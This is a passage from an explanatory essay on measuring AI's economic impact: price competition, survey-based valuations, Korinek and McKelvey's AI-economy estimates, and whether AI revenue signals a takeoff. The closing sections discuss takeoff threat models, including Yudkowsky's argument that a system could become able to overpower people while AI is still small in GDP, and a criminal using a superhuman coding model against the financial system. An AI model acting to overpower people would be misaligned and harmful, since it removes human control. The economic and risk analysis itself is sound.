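Competition can keep AI's share of spending small even when AI does a lot of useful work. Suppose a person charges $100 for a report that an AI system can produce for $1. If one company controls the system, it can charge perhaps $90. If ten companies sell equally good systems, they undercut one another until the price is close to $1. AI does the same work in both cases, but revenue is about 90 times higher in the first. With ten sellers, customers save about $99 per report and spend it elsewhere.

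In an essay on AI and GDP, Turner argues that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, should make drug discovery faster and cheaper. But Turner adds that when a drug's patent expires, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and its contribution to measured GDP collapses while patients keep the benefit. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948.

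One way to estimate the value that spending leaves out is to ask users how much money they would need to give up a service. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI, and reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the average American user wanted $98 to go without it for a month. With 82 million regular users, that came to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what those users paid. These answers depend on what people think they could use instead, and they measure personal benefit rather than extra output.

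Korinek and McKelvey instead approach the gap by measuring what AI produces. They estimate the American AI economy at $250 billion in 2025, which breaks down as follows.

| Part of the AI economy, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 110 |
| AI services | 164 |
| Less electricity and labour | −23 |
| Total | 251 |

Adjusted for quality, this economy grew by about 2,600% a year in both 2024 and 2025. The $164 billion is estimated from the cost of the computing used plus a 50% markup, not from sales, so it includes answers that companies give away free.

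They calculate an upper bound by assuming that users turned all of this improvement into finished goods and services, which would have added about 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The result depends heavily on the prices used to value the extra output. AI services came to about 0.23% of GDP in 2024, and their adjusted quantity grew 38-fold over the next year. The extra output in 2025 would be worth nearly 9% of GDP at 2024 prices but only about 0.5% at 2025 prices. The official US method averages the two, which gives a little over 4%.

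Neither set of prices is wrong, but both assume that a better answer is worth to users what the token market charges for it. Someone who asked one question a day in 2024 gains little from being able to ask 38. The half-point figure is closer to what people would have paid for the extra output in 2025. The larger figure is relevant only if people use the cheap services for work that had been held up for lack of them.

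### Data centres and AI services

Investment in AI and spending on AI services enter GDP differently. Building a data centre adds to GDP at once, because the statistics count the building and its equipment as final investment. Imported chips reduce the effect, since statisticians subtract imports. When a law firm pays for an AI service, the payment is a cost of producing legal advice. The service raises GDP only if it helps the firm produce more or better advice, or if it frees people who then produce something else.

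AI investment can therefore raise growth for several years before AI makes anyone more productive. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI computing infrastructure was about 0.8% of US GDP early in 2026. That spending reflects what companies expect to earn from AI. Investment can exceed demand for a long time, as it did when telephone companies laid far more fibre than their customers could use. If the investment stopped, growth would fall even if people's use of AI kept rising.

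Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes $110 billion of computing for training, an investment in models that pays off only through services sold later or through better research. This part is the most relevant to a takeoff, because a company may spend it on research into the next model without selling anything.

### Revenue as a sign of takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI will have a large economic effect before it transforms the world. Before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful system, someone will build a slightly weaker one that is already very valuable, and many companies will compete for the revenue. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world has ever sustained.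 If he is right, rapidly growing AI revenue will be a warning sign well before the most dangerous systems arrive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, disagreed with Christiano in a series of debates in 2021. He argued that rules, habits and slow organisations keep useful technology out of much of the economy, so a system could become able to overpower people while AI was still a small part of GDP. He also expected some abilities to arrive suddenly, without a long period in which weaker versions earned large sums.

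Events since then support part of each view. Revenue did arrive before any transformation of the economy. But in July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was still only about 0.3% of US GDP, while Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, apparently with AI's help. To reach 10% of today's GDP, the combined revenue would have to double five times. That would take five years if it doubled every year, and less than a year and a half if it grew as fast as Anthropic's did in the year to the third quarter. If the loop in which AI speeds up AI research moved faster than that, revenue would lag behind it.

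Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company's best models can do. The labs use unreleased models for their own research, so the most important use of AI for a takeoff may bring in no revenue. Price competition can hold revenue down as AI becomes more capable and more companies can supply it.

AI companies' revenue can also rise without a takeoff. When AI replaces translators or junior programmers, these companies collect part of what those workers used to earn, but total output may grow only a little.

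Revenue is more informative when read alongside prices. If AI's share of spending keeps rising for many years across many kinds of work, while the price of a given level of ability falls steeply, buyers are finding that AI can replace many other things. This matches the economy with an elasticity of 1.5 in the invented example. Another sign would be AI's price falling more slowly, or even rising, which Korinek and McKelvey think could happen once buyers compare it with wages. AI's growing output would then show up as revenue and GDP, possibly suddenly. Korinek and McKelvey also expect interest rates to rise as AI investment competes for electricity, equipment and skilled people, although heavy investment in anything would have that effect.

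A takeoff in capability could do serious harm before any of these signs appear. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Growth has to wait until machines can do nearly all essential tasks, but an attacker needs to disrupt only one. A model that is superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else might add little to GDP, yet a criminal could use it to disable the financial system.
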